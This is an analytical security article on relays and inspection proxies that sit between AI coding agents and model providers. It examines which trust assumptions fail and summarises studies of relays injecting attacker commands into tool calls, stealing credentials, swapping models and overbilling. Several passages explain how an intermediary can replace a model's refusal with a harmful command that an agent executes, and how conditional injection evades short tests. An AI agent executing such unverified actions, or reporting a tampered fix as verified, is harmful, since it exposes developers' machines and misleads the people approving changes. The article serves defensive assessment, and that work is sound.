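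They use a simple model in which a response *r* has two parts, the prose *x* that a person reads and the field *c* that the agent executes, so *r* = (*x*, *c*). The agent should execute *c* only if it came from the model. On a direct connection, the agent can skip that check because nobody in between could have changed *c*. Agents were designed for that case. When a relay joins the path, the agent still executes any well-formed *c* it receives, even though it may not have come from the model.

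Luo and colleagues stress that the weakness exists even when a relay is fully compliant, and that vetting relays more strictly won't remove it. They apply the argument equally to commercial relays, self-hosted relays and company gateways.

The argument is sound on its main point, but two of its steps are too simple. The first is the assumption that a direct connection is safe. Luo and colleagues leave interception of the connection itself out of their analysis, but on a laptop that trusts an inspection proxy's root certificate, an agent that calls the provider's own address can still receive a rewritten answer. A finding of "no relay" therefore gives less assurance than the threat model implies, and the assessor needs the whole trace before relying on it.

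The other is the claim that users never permitted changes to what the agent executes, though they do permit some changes to the message that contains it. Wu and colleagues treat format conversion, stored answers and a fallback model the user has accepted as normal service. Anthropic tells relay operators that if they forward requests to a cloud provider that uses a different format, the relay is responsible for the conversion. A rule that let relays read messages but never change them would forbid work that customers pay for. The rule has to distinguish changes that alter what the agent does from those that don't, and nothing in an ordinary relay enforces that distinction.

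Anthropic advises operators to inspect requests without modifying them, but the reason it gives is compatibility, since altered requests can fail or lose features. One of its services comes closer to limiting such changes. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check on thinking blocks, which are records of the model's reasoning that the client sends back on later turns. On recent Claude models, each block is tied to the system prompt, tools and messages that came before it. If a relay has since changed any of these, the service can reject the request.

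This check gives developers little warning. Anthropic introduced it to stop competitors from copying its models' reasoning, a practice known as distillation, and it covers the context sent to the model but not the answer that comes back. When a request is rejected, Claude Code removes the old thinking blocks, tries again, and leaves them out from then on. The developer may notice nothing, except perhaps that the agent is slightly less capable.

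### Superfish, failure by failure

An inspection proxy resembles Superfish most closely in its mechanism, since both re-sign certificates with an added root. A relay gets similar power over a narrower range of traffic through a different mechanism.

| What went wrong with Superfish | Relay | Inspection proxy |
|---|---|---|
| It read traffic to every site in order to place shopping ads | It reads whole conversations, though routing needs little more than a model name and a credential | It reads whatever the organisation hasn't exempted |
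| Buyers didn't know about it before purchase | Whoever set the address knows, but an application's users may not | IT staff know, and others depend on being told |
| The browser showed a normal connection | The connection is normal, with a genuine certificate | The added root makes the connection look normal |
| Opting out stopped only the ads | Removing the address works, for each program that has it | Users usually can't opt out |
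| It checked websites' certificates badly | The client can't see how well the relay checks the provider's | The client can't see how well the proxy checks any site's |
| Every laptop had the same private key | There is no added root, but the relay may hold many customers' credentials | The risk depends on whether each customer has a separate key |
| The root stayed after removal of the program | The relay may keep old messages and credentials | The root stays until someone deletes it |
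| No company reviewed the whole | Provider, relay and application maker may each check only their own part | The organisation has to review the product itself |

The similarity to Superfish is strongest in the first and third rows. In each case, an intermediary gets the full text, the connection looks ordinary to the user, and the intermediary has more power than its stated purpose requires. The remedy Luo and colleagues propose shows that relays don't need to read a message to route it, because it can hide the message while leaving the model name readable.

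Superfish's opt-out has a milder modern parallel in Cursor. Owners who declined Superfish's ads still had their traffic intercepted, and Cursor users who enter a private endpoint still have their traffic routed through Cursor's servers. Cursor states this openly, which Superfish did not, but in both cases the setting a user would naturally try leaves the intermediary able to read the traffic.

Responsibility is also spread out, as it was with Superfish. Anthropic says it doesn't endorse, maintain or audit third-party relay products, which is reasonable for a provider to say about other companies' software. So a customer who assumes somebody upstream has checked the relay is making roughly the same assumption Lenovo made about Komodia.

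The differences also affect what an assessor does next. Superfish left the same traces on every affected laptop, so CISA could tell owners to look for a root issued to "Superfish, Inc." and network administrators to look for a particular web request the program sent whenever the computer started or shut down. A relay needs no forged certificate and leaves no such trace, but it has a name, and its address is in a setting that anyone with access can read. At least the first relay in a chain is therefore easier to find than Superfish was.

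A named relay is usually one that somebody chose, which changes the question of consent. The developer who typed in the address can't complain of a hidden program, but it is less clear how far that choice extends to other people. Someone who uses a finished application never chose the relay behind it, and a developer may have no say if the company has set the address centrally. Anthropic lets an administrator make one relay the only permitted destination, after which Claude Code will not connect anywhere else, including directly to Anthropic. This stops developers from using a cheap and unknown relay, but it also stops them from avoiding a bad official one. People who didn't choose the relay are in a position closer to that of Lenovo's customers, who got whatever the company had agreed to on their behalf.

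The remaining difference is that an agent may execute what a relay or inspection proxy has changed, whereas Superfish's changes only appeared on a screen. The FTC warned that Superfish's shared key made it easier for attackers to deceive owners into downloading malicious software. An attacker doesn't need to deceive anyone when an agent runs commands without asking.

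## Which trust assumptions survive an intermediary

People who act on a model's answers, or let an agent act on them, rely on assumptions that are roughly true on a direct connection to the provider. The table shows whether ten of these assumptions still hold when the connection runs through a relay or an inspection proxy. "Fails" means that nothing in an ordinary setup guarantees the assumption. It may still be true if the intermediary's operator is honest and competent, but the user has to rely on that.

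| Assumption | Verdict | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The connection is encrypted | Holds for one connection only | Encryption that only the provider can undo |
| 2. The other end is who it claims to be | Relay: holds for one connection only. Inspection proxy: fails | Proof of identity that comes from the provider itself |
| 3. Key pinning would catch a substitute | Fails | A client that enforces pins for every root, or ignores added roots |
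| 4. The provider received what the user wrote | Fails | A client signature that the provider checks |
| 5. The client received what the model produced | Fails | A provider signature that the client checks before acting |
| 6. The named model answered | Fails | A signed statement of the model, or attestation |
| 7. Earlier turns are unaltered | Fails, with a partial check on some models | A client signature over the whole history |
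| 8. Reported usage and logs are true | Fails | Records that come directly from the provider |
| 9. Safety training limits what the agent executes | Fails | The same as for 5 |
| 10. A person who approves an action sees what the model proposed | Fails, though the person does see what will run | The same as for 5 |

### 1. The connection is encrypted

The assumption that traffic is encrypted in transit partly survives, because encryption still keeps out an eavesdropper on the client's Wi-Fi. But the client negotiated encryption only for its connection to the intermediary. It can't tell how well the intermediary encrypts the next connection, or whether that connection is encrypted at all.

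The later connections may not be secure. Durumeric and colleagues tested twelve corporate interception appliances in 2016, and eleven exposed connections to known attacks by default. Those products are a decade old, but clients today have no better way to check what happens beyond the first connection.

Encryption that only the provider could undo would restore the assumption if it left the routing fields readable, as Luo and colleagues' design does.

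### 2. The other end is who it claims to be

Under Superfish, a browser could accept a certificate in a bank's name while connected to a program on the same laptop rather than directly to the bank. An inspection proxy puts the client in the same position, though usually with the employer's knowledge.

With a relay, the certificate check correctly identifies the relay but verifies nothing about the provider behind it. In the arrangement that Luo and colleagues describe, the client identifies itself to the relay with one credential, and the relay identifies itself to the provider with another. The provider may therefore know which account is paying but not who wrote the text it receives.

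If a client accepts only its own bundled roots, an inspecting proxy can't pose as the provider, but the connection fails. Anthropic says Claude Code now reports a certificate failure on the first attempt, whereas older versions used up their retries first. The company then has to exempt the provider's address from inspection or accept the proxy as an endpoint. No such setting helps with a relay, because its certificate is genuine. Only something that originates with the provider, such as a signature on its answers, can show that the provider was involved.

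### 3. Key pinning would catch a substitute

With key pinning, a browser keeps a list of acceptable keys for a website and rejects any certificate chain that contains none of them, even if the chain is otherwise valid. This looks like the right defence against Superfish, whose re-signed certificates were valid but had the wrong keys.

Certificate pinning wouldn't have stopped an intermediary that used a locally added root. According to Durumeric and colleagues, Chrome, Firefox and Safari enforced pins only when the certificate chain ended in a root that came with the browser or operating system, and Internet Explorer and Edge had no pinning at all. Google's and Mozilla's documentation still describes this exception for locally added roots in Chrome and Firefox. The *Chrome Security FAQ*, published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, acknowledges that both company filters and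 malware can use the exception to get around pinning.

Chromium defends the exception on the grounds that anyone able to add a root to a computer could also alter Chrome itself. Chrome therefore treats an added root as consent to interception, and shows its usual sign of a secure connection. This is reasonable on a company laptop, since the IT department controls the machine anyway. It applies poorly to Superfish, because Lenovo's customers hadn't knowingly consented to anything. The argument also assumes that only the party who installed a root can use it, but once the private key for Superfish's root was public, a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network could use the root without ever having controlled the laptop.

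Firefox lets users choose whether to enforce pins for roots they have added. Mozilla's *SecurityEngineering/Public Key Pinning* lists a default level, which skips pins for those roots, and a strict level, which always enforces them. In a bug report to Mozilla, a user called dkg objected to the default. He had installed a root to reach a few private sites, and complained that this removed the protection of pinning across the rest of the web. The complaint is fair, because the holder of that root could now impersonate pinned sites unrelated to the private ones.

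Chromium also pins keys for only a small built-in list of sites, and websites can no longer set their own pins (Stark 2022, *Changes to Chromium's public key pinning implementation*). An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that an AI provider's site has any pins.

#### Certificate transparency has the same exception

Certificate transparency is a newer safeguard in which certification authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested. Chrome blocks a connection if the certificate comes from a publicly trusted authority and lacks proof of logging. Firefox has done the same on desktop computers since version 135 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

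Neither browser applies the transparency rule to added roots. Keeler told a reader that Firefox requires no transparency information from custom authorities. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* adds that the logs won't accept certificates from locally installed authorities, so a re-signed certificate couldn't meet the rule even if it applied. A provider that watches the logs for misuse of its name therefore won't find the certificates that inspection proxies issue for it.

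Chrome makes one exception in the user's favour when it connects to a website over QUIC, a newer alternative to the TCP transport protocol. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in November 2025, says that over QUIC, Chrome takes account of local settings only when they remove trust. A re-signed certificate should therefore fail. But users can't rely on this protection, because Chrome accepts added roots over TCP, and websites that offer QUIC generally offer TCP as well.

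The trust assumption holds against an inspection proxy only if the user sets Firefox to its strict pinning level or uses a client that ignores added root certificates. Pinning doesn't help against a relay, because the client never tries to reach the provider's address.

### 4. The provider received what the user wrote

The assumption that the provider receives what the user wrote often fails for reasons nobody would object to, such as an application adding its own instructions or an employer's proxy removing customers' names. The provider can't distinguish these edits from hostile ones, because both can arrive over a valid connection with the same valid credential. The credential shows that the sender may use the account, but not that the account's user wrote the message.

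The model is in a similar position, since it receives the request as text and has to judge how far to trust each part. Anthropic tries to help by assigning different kinds of text to different parts of the request. Its documentation tells developers to send a file only as a tool result if the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust it. This advice makes sense only if Claude is more cautious with tool results than with, say, the user's own messages.

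An intermediary that can edit a request can also choose where text appears in it. It could present a stranger's words as the user's, or as standing instructions from the application. Appropriate caution toward tool results works well against a malicious web page, whose author controls the content of a tool result but not its place in the request. That caution does not help when the text arrives under another label, so it works much less well against a relay, whose operator controls both content and placement.

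A signature that the client makes and the provider checks would restore the assumption. In a chat application, though, the operator's server usually sends the final request. Its signature would cover the text after the application had changed it, so the user would still have to trust the application.

### 5. The client received what the model produced

Luo and colleagues, who write an answer as *r* = (*x*, *c*), prose and action, set auth_S(*c*) = 1 when the model S really produced *c*. What an agent ought to do, and what agents do now, can then be written in two lines:

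```
what would be safe:    exec(c) only if auth_S(c) = 1
what agents do now:    exec(c)
```

The two lines have the same effect only if nobody on the path can replace *c* with another action, *c′*. Luo and colleagues name Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and Continue as agents that do not check an action's origin, and they call this missing check the response-path integrity gap.

The client's other checks don't establish that an action came unaltered from the model. A schema check establishes that the action has the right form, and the TLS check establishes that the answer came from the relay. Luo and colleagues argue that the text around an altered action can be genuine output from the same model, so a comparison of writing style would reveal nothing unusual.

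They conclude that neither the provider nor the client can solve this problem alone. The provider has to attach proof to the action that only it could have produced, such as a signature, and the client has to check that proof before carrying out the action.

Even that would not detect an intermediary that alters the user's request and leaves the answer alone. The model really did produce *c*, so auth_S(*c*) = 1 and the check passes, but *c* answers a question the user never asked. Assumption 5 can therefore hold while assumption 4 fails, so a complete remedy has to tie the answer to the request that the client sent.

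### 6. The named model answered

The model name in a response is ordinary text that an intermediary can change. A mismatch between the model requested and the model named isn't necessarily fraud. Anthropic warns developers that a router or a fallback after a refusal can change the model without any action by their own code, and that another company's model may take a turn in the conversation.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines how governments and companies could oversee AI models in use. Ansari classifies adversaries by capability and role, and the threats he lists include a deployer who lies about which model is running. Fifteen of the twenty oversight mechanisms he reviews already have commercial technology behind them, but he finds that this readiness holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability.

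Ansari has regulators and states in mind, and a company choosing a relay needs much less assurance than a treaty requires. But his qualification still applies to relays, because a report on the model's identity does not guard against a dishonest operator if it depends on that operator's cooperation.

This assumption is also the weakest of the ten on a direct connection, where the user has to trust the provider about which model ran. Removing the relay or adding a provider's signature that covers the model's name returns the user to that position. Stronger assurance requires attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which program is running. Outside tests of an answer's characteristics can provide evidence of which model ran, but not proof.

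### 7. Earlier turns are unaltered

For ordinary messages, this assumption fails in the same way as assumption 4, because the client resends the history and the provider reads whatever arrives. The model's reasoning is a partial exception, since some providers now protect it.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each Claude thinking block that the client sends back has a "signature" field containing an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Anthropic's service decrypts the field and confirms that Claude produced the reasoning.

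The field's name is a little misleading, because the client can't check the field as it would a TLS signature. Anthropic tells developers to treat the field as opaque, so only Anthropic learns anything from the check.

#### Preserved thinking

Preserved thinking, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, goes further by tying each block to the system prompt, tools and messages before it. A request fails if any of these have changed, unless the developer has chosen to have the service drop the affected blocks. The model then answers without those blocks, and the response lists them.

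Coverage depends on the model and the age of the account. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applies the check to every account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies the check only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. The technical documentation also lists Mythos 5.1 as having the check. The same cutoff date applies to accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. If a relay uses its own account with the provider, the relevant age is that account's, and the relay's customers may not know it.

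Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent distillation. Without it, a customer could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The adversary Anthropic has in mind is therefore the account holder, which explains most of what the check can and can't do for a user behind a relay.

This check can expose an intermediary that starts rewriting a conversation partway through, but it can't establish that the conversation was right to begin with, because the provider has only its own earlier copy for comparison. If the user's first message was changed before it reached the provider, the changed version counts as the original. An intact block also doesn't show that the tool call after it reached the client unaltered, because the block is tied only to what came before it.

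Innocent edits also set off the check. Anthropic's examples are programs that summarise older turns to save space, insert reminders, or change the available tools during a session. It thinks summarising by the client is probably the most common cause. OpenRouter suggests that developers audit edits to their transcripts by using the option to drop blocks and logging the resulting reports. This is a sensible way to find accidental changes, but it won't reliably catch a dishonest relay, because the reports come back through that relay.

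On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. The service drops it without returning an error in any other account. So if a relay spread one customer's conversation over several unlinked accounts, the model would keep losing its earlier reasoning. The customer might notice only slower answers and higher token use.

#### Google's thought signatures

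Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar field for the Gemini models. It also holds an encrypted form of the model's reasoning, which the client sends back. Google's example is a request to check a flight and book a taxi if the flight is delayed. The model first calls the flight tool, and the client's next request has to include the signature that came with that call. After the taxi call, the client has to return both signatures. If one is missing, Gemini 3 models reject the request.

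The check is narrower than Anthropic's. Google enforces it only for tool calls made since the user's last message. If the model makes two calls at once, only the first has a signature. Google also documents a way to skip the check for calls that its model didn't produce, such as those in a conversation moved over from another model. The errors Google describes arise when a signature is missing, not when the surrounding conversation has changed. Google says the check is meant to help the model maintain its reasoning over several steps, and it seems adequate for that.

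Neither company's scheme gives the user anything to verify. A client signature over the whole history would offer more protection if the provider checked it. Keeping the conversation on the provider's servers, which OpenAI allows, also reduces the exposure, because the client no longer resends old turns through the relay with each request. But the stored copy still contains what the provider received, which the relay could have altered.

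### 8. Reported usage and logs are true

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. They usually return the token count with the answer, so an intermediary can change the count.

Customers can't verify the token count from the visible text when a model reasons, because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning but the client receives only a summary or, by default on many models, no reasoning text. Anthropic says the billed count won't match the number of tokens a customer can see. Developers can't turn reasoning off on some models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. For any single request, a moderately inflated bill can therefore look the same as an honest one.

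To check a relay's figures, a customer needs a record that doesn't pass through the relay. A customer with its own account at the provider can use the provider's bill. If the relay pays the provider from its own account, the customer gets no such bill and has only the relay's figures.

Logs have the same weakness. An operator can store its log so that nobody can alter an entry later, which helps in a dispute but doesn't show that the entry was true when the operator wrote it.

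### 9. Safety training limits what the agent executes

Providers train their models to refuse certain requests and avoid harmful actions. Luo and colleagues observe that this training affects only what the model generates, while the agent executes what it receives.

On a direct connection, the agent executes an action that the trained model was willing to propose. With an intermediary, the only guarantee is that the action fits the tool's schema. If the tool can run any command on a developer's computer, every command fits. The model's refusal doesn't prevent this, because an intermediary can replace the refusal with a well-formed call, which the agent would run.

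The worst case is an intermediary that alters the model's answers, because safety training can't protect against changes made after the model has responded. If the intermediary alters the request instead, the model still has to write the harmful action itself, and its training may lead it to decline.

Client-side filters are a natural second line of defence, but they look for malicious content and don't establish where it came from. Luo and colleagues report that such filters had a detection rate of only 30 percent on coding tasks, and that other defences in the agent made the agent substantially less useful.

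A check on origin would restore the protection that training gave, which is considerable but imperfect. The other approach is to limit what the tools can do. For instance, a coding agent that works in an isolated copy of a project can't reach the developer's other files. These limits are worth having even on a direct connection, since they don't depend on the model's judgement.

### 10. A person who approves an action sees what the model proposed

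An honest client shows the person the action it received and is about to run, so part of the assumption survives. Approval remains a real safeguard for a short command with an obvious effect, such as deleting a folder.

It is a weaker safeguard when the person relies on other evidence. Luo and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to repair a security flaw. The model writes a correct repair, but a relay changes one of the edits and introduces a new flaw. The project's tests still pass because they check whether the program works, not whether it is secure. The agent then reports a verified repair. A developer who reads the report and the test results would see good reason to approve the change.

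People also approve a model's proposed changes more readily when they have found the model reliable in the past. With an intermediary in between, that experience reflects both the model and the intermediary, and it stops being a reliable guide if the intermediary's operator changes its conduct. A signature check would distinguish the model's output from the intermediary's, as long as the client ran the check before asking for approval. Without one, a reviewer should scrutinize a proposed change as they would code from an unknown contributor.

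## What intermediaries to AI models have been found to do

Since late 2025, four research teams have sent requests through relays and checked the responses. None tested employers' inspection proxies, so the figures below are about relays, except for those about a few browser extensions that collected people's conversations.

### Tampering and stolen credentials

Liu and colleagues ran the largest test, published in April 2026. They bought access to 28 relays from two Chinese marketplaces, Taobao and Xianyu, and from shops built on Shopify, and collected 400 free relays from public online communities. Crosley (2026) describes the design in detail in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers opened an account with each relay and ran a coding agent through it inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The tasks led the agent to run commands, install software and change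 files, as it would for a real developer. The sandbox executed every tool call that came back and recorded what happened.

Liu and colleagues counted a relay as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also exposed bait credentials to the relays: keys to Amazon's cloud service and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

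| What happened | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The relay injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| It did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone later used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The nine injecting relays were 2.1 percent of the 428 tested. That is probably an undercount for this sample, because a relay can be harmless until a particular condition is met. One of the two conditional relays left the first 50 requests unchanged, so a short trial would have missed it. The other acted only in sessions where the agent ran commands without asking, and only on projects in certain programming languages. Liu and colleagues warn that other relays may have had conditions that their tests never met.

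The table gives little reason to think paying for a relay protects the customer. One of the 28 paid relays injected code. Nobody used a credential planted with a paid relay, but a sample of 28 would show no cases about 30 percent of the time even if paid relays were as bad as free ones in this respect.

It is also unclear who used the credentials, because relays often buy access from other relays, and each one in the chain can read the traffic. A used credential shows that someone along the path took it, but that person may not work for the relay the customer chose.

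Liu and colleagues tested this second-hand exposure in two further experiments. They leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that relay operators use, and strangers ran 100 million tokens through it. They also set up badly secured decoy relays on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Much of that was probably routine scanning, but other people's relay traffic then began to flow through the decoys, and these users had no practical way to learn that a stranger's server was handling their work. The traffic came to about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials, in coding sessions that covered 398 projects or machines.

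### Answers that differ from the official model's

Three of the teams tested whether customers get the model they pay for. The most recent of these studies, by Wu and colleagues in October 2026, used the newest models and covered 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten relays charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official service usually answered correctly and at least two cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each relay and the official service every question five times, and flagged a relay if its accuracy differed from the official service's by more than chance would readily explain.

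Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.07), which is suggestive but misses the usual 5 percent threshold. A stricter count, which required a relay to be flagged under four scoring rules, included seven of the cheap relays and one of the others (p = 0.02). They added that count after seeing the first result and warn against treating it as stronger evidence.

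The flagged gaps also vary widely in size. At one cheap relay, Claude Opus 5 answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 100 percent at the official service. At another, the gap for GPT-6 Astra was less than 6 percentage points.

#### The retest

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later with fresh official answers, on 35 of the original 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine combinations had a flag in both rounds, five only in the first, two only in the second and 19 in neither. Six relays had at least one flag in each round.

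Three of the five lost flags were based on gaps of less than 9 points, so they may have been noise. The other two were based on gaps of 18 and 24 points, both of which nearly vanished. At one relay that charged the official price, GPT-6 Astra matched the official service in the first round but fell about 25 points behind in the second. In some answers it said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while in others it answered the same question correctly. The relay may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model, which would explain the mixed answers, but Wu and colleagues couldn't confirm this. A customer who tested the relay only in early October would have passed it.

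#### Shadow APIs in research papers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a less open part of the market. They call a relay a "shadow API" if it resells access to official models in places the providers don't serve, uses its own credentials, and doesn't disclose where requests go. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. People with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four of the services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

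Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues audited three popular services, with eight models on each. They used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 (45.83 percent) did not match the advertised model. The model that two of the services offered as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open model. When the researchers tested fingerprinting on honest services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged only 3 percent of cases.

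A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee normal performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three services, yet its score on a set of medical exam questions fell from about 84 percent at Google to about 37 percent at each service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money, which would explain how the genuine model could score so much lower.

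These results also matter to people who never use a shadow API, because they may rely on papers that used one. When Zhang and colleagues tried to get harmful answers out of Gemini 2.5 Flash, they had less success through the shadow APIs than through Google. A safety researcher who used one of those services would have underestimated the risk from the official model.

#### Ten commercial relays

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial relays with GateScope, a tool they built. They trained software to recognise 24 models from the structure and accuracy of their answers. It identified 97 percent of answers from the official GPT-5 as GPT-5. For the GPT-5 offered by one relay the figure was the same, but for another relay's it was only 13 percent. For GPT-4o, the figure ranged from 47 to 95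 percent across the relays.

GateScope also ran 25-turn conversations in which the model had to remember a role and a changed preference. The official GPT-4o remembered in all five runs. Through one relay, it passed the check at turn 24 in only one of five runs, possibly because the relay had dropped earlier messages or switched to a weaker model. However, GPT-4o mini remembered better through one relay than at the official service, which suggests that the relay was serving something other than GPT-4o mini or managing the conversation differently.

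The studies disagree somewhat about price. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a shadow API's price and how much accuracy it lost, while Wu and colleagues flagged cheap relays more often. One analysis covered three services and the other 20, so both results could easily be due to chance. Neither study supports choosing a relay by its price, since Wu and colleagues also flagged relays that charged the full official rate.

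### Disabled tools and extra tokens

In the knowledge test for Claude Opus 5, Wu and colleagues listed a dummy tool in their requests and told the model not to use any tools. Four relays still returned tool calls, 30 in all, 24 of them from a single relay. The official service returned none, and neither did any relay in the second round. The calls did no harm because the dummy tool did nothing and the client ignored them, but an agent might have run a real tool that its developer had switched off.

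Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one question, the official service counted 36 tokens, while three relays each reported about 4,400. Most of the extra tokens were reported as cached, meaning text that a provider has stored from earlier requests and charges for at a lower rate. A relay could produce this pattern by adding the same long instructions to every request or by changing the count.

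Customers can pay for these tokens even when the bill looks correct. At the six relays where Wu and colleagues could read the account balance, the charge matched the reported usage at the listed price to the cent. One of those six was among the five with large surpluses, so its customers were paying for the extra tokens. The sums were small in the test, where cached input made up about 11 of the 40 cents this relay charged for its GPT-6 Astra calls. A company that sends millions of short requests would notice the difference if it had an official count to compare against.

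Lin and colleagues found plainer overcharging. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten relays they studied charged exactly what their published prices and reported usage implied, one charged 7.6 percent too much, and one 62.8 percent too much. The calculation uses each relay's own usage report, so it would not detect a relay that inflated its reported usage and then billed accurately for the inflated amount.

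### Whether the two main studies conflict

Wu and colleagues also looked for malicious additions to answers. They asked for code and for help setting up software, screened 3,332 answers over the two rounds, and confirmed no injections. This seems at first to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding of nine relays that made injections.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relays | 428, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities | 20 with English websites that take cards or PayPal |
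| Work sent | Tasks for a coding agent with tools | Separate requests for code or setup help |
| Tool calls | Executed in a sandbox | Never executed |
| Planted credentials | Yes | No |
| What counted as injection | A tool call rewritten to serve an attacker | A harmful addition to the answer |
| Relays found injecting | 9 | 0 |

Sample size alone could account for the difference. If 2.1 percent of relays inject code, the chance that 20 relays picked at random include none is

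```
(1 - 9/428)^20 = 0.65
```

or about 65 percent. (The first round of screening covered only 19 of the 20, which barely changes the result.) Wu and colleagues' relays all charge for use, so the rate among Liu and colleagues' paid relays may be the better comparison. That rate is 1 in 28, which gives a 48 percent chance of finding none. But a single case says very little about the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 18 percent.

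The 3,332 answers make the negative result look stronger than it is. Wu and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 0.09 percent on the share of answers with a confirmed injection, treating every answer as independent. But an assessor wants to know how many relays inject, and hundreds of clean answers from one relay are not evidence about another. Finding no injectors among 20 relays rules out only rates above about 14 percent. The researchers would have needed about 140 relays to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one injector if 2.1 percent of relays injected.

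The calculation also assumes that Wu and colleagues' test would have caught any injecting relay in the sample, which is probably false. The relays that Liu and colleagues caught were rewriting tool calls, but Wu and colleagues asked for text, so a relay that rewrites only tool calls would have had nothing to change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their requests might not trigger attacks that depend on an agent's tools, credentials or long conversations, and they advise against pooling the two sets of rates.

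So the studies don't conflict. Wu and colleagues' result is mildly reassuring for someone who reads a model's answers through a relay with a proper website and ordinary payment. It is much less reassuring for someone who runs a coding agent through a relay bought on a marketplace, which is the case Liu and colleagues tested.

### Malice, cost-cutting and format conversion

Malice is the only good explanation for emptying a wallet or for what Liu and colleagues counted as injection, because no legitimate service needs to steal from a customer or replace a customer's command with an attacker's. The operator might not be responsible, however, since an outsider can break into an honest relay's software, as happened to LiteLLM in March 2026.

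Model swaps are harder to interpret. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which proposes another way to detect them, lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes. The financial motive is clear when a service charges the official price for GPT-5 and its answers resemble those of a small open model. But a swap doesn't always mean a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues also found a service that charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash while its answers resembled those of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. They call such cases deceptive claims, though they say their evidence doesn't establish the operator's intent. An operator who buys from another relay may also have been deceived.

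Many of Wu and colleagues' flags could have an innocent cause. One relay that charged the official price wrapped each request in instructions meant for a coding program, which may explain both its 59,500 extra tokens and its 19-point drop in accuracy with Claude Opus 5. In an early trial, Wu and colleagues removed a line telling Claude Opus 5 to say so if it didn't know an answer, and its score rose from 6 out of 40 to 20 out of 40. A relay could therefore cause a large drop in accuracy by adding a sentence, without changing the model.

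The tool calls that arrived even though tools were disabled may be the most ordinary fault. A setting such as "use no tools" could get lost when a relay translates a request into another provider's format. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the relay, the service behind it or the translation was responsible. The motive hardly matters to the developer, because the client should refuse a forbidden tool call whatever caused it.

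### Browser extensions that collected conversations

The best-documented case of an intermediary collecting conversations is Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy extension with about six million users on Chrome. In December 2025 Koi, a security company that sells software for screening extensions, reported that the extension contained code that copied people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants and sent them to its publisher. Three related extensions had the same code, and the four together had more than eight million installations.

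The publisher added the code in an automatic update on 9 July 2025, so people who had already installed the extension got it without doing anything. Koi says these users never saw the new consent notice, which mentioned AI chats but presented the monitoring as protection. The privacy policy, however, stated that the company collected prompts and answers and disclosed prompts for marketing analysis. Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge, which is supposed to follow a manual review.

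The controls failed much as Superfish's opt-out did. The extension had an "AI protection" feature that warned users about sharing personal data, but according to Koi, the collection continued even when users turned that feature off or disconnected the VPN.

Antipov (2026), in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном*, reports that a Californian user sued the publisher, Urban Cyber Security, on 3 December 2026 and is seeking class-action status. The company denies that it collected conversations covertly. Antipov also cautions that the number of installations isn't the number of victims, and that nobody outside the company knows how many conversations it collected or passed on.

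Other extensions have also taken users' AI conversations, with less pretence of consent. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) describes two that posed as productivity tools, one of which also had a "Featured" badge. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* reported on a prompt-writing aid with about 100,000 users that took conversations from nine AI services.

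### What the relay studies could not observe

Koi could establish what Urban VPN Proxy collected because an extension runs on the user's computer, where a researcher can read its code and watch what it sends. A relay runs on its operator's servers, where it can store every conversation without affecting the answers it returns, and none of the four teams could detect this. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that relays don't secretly keep conversations.

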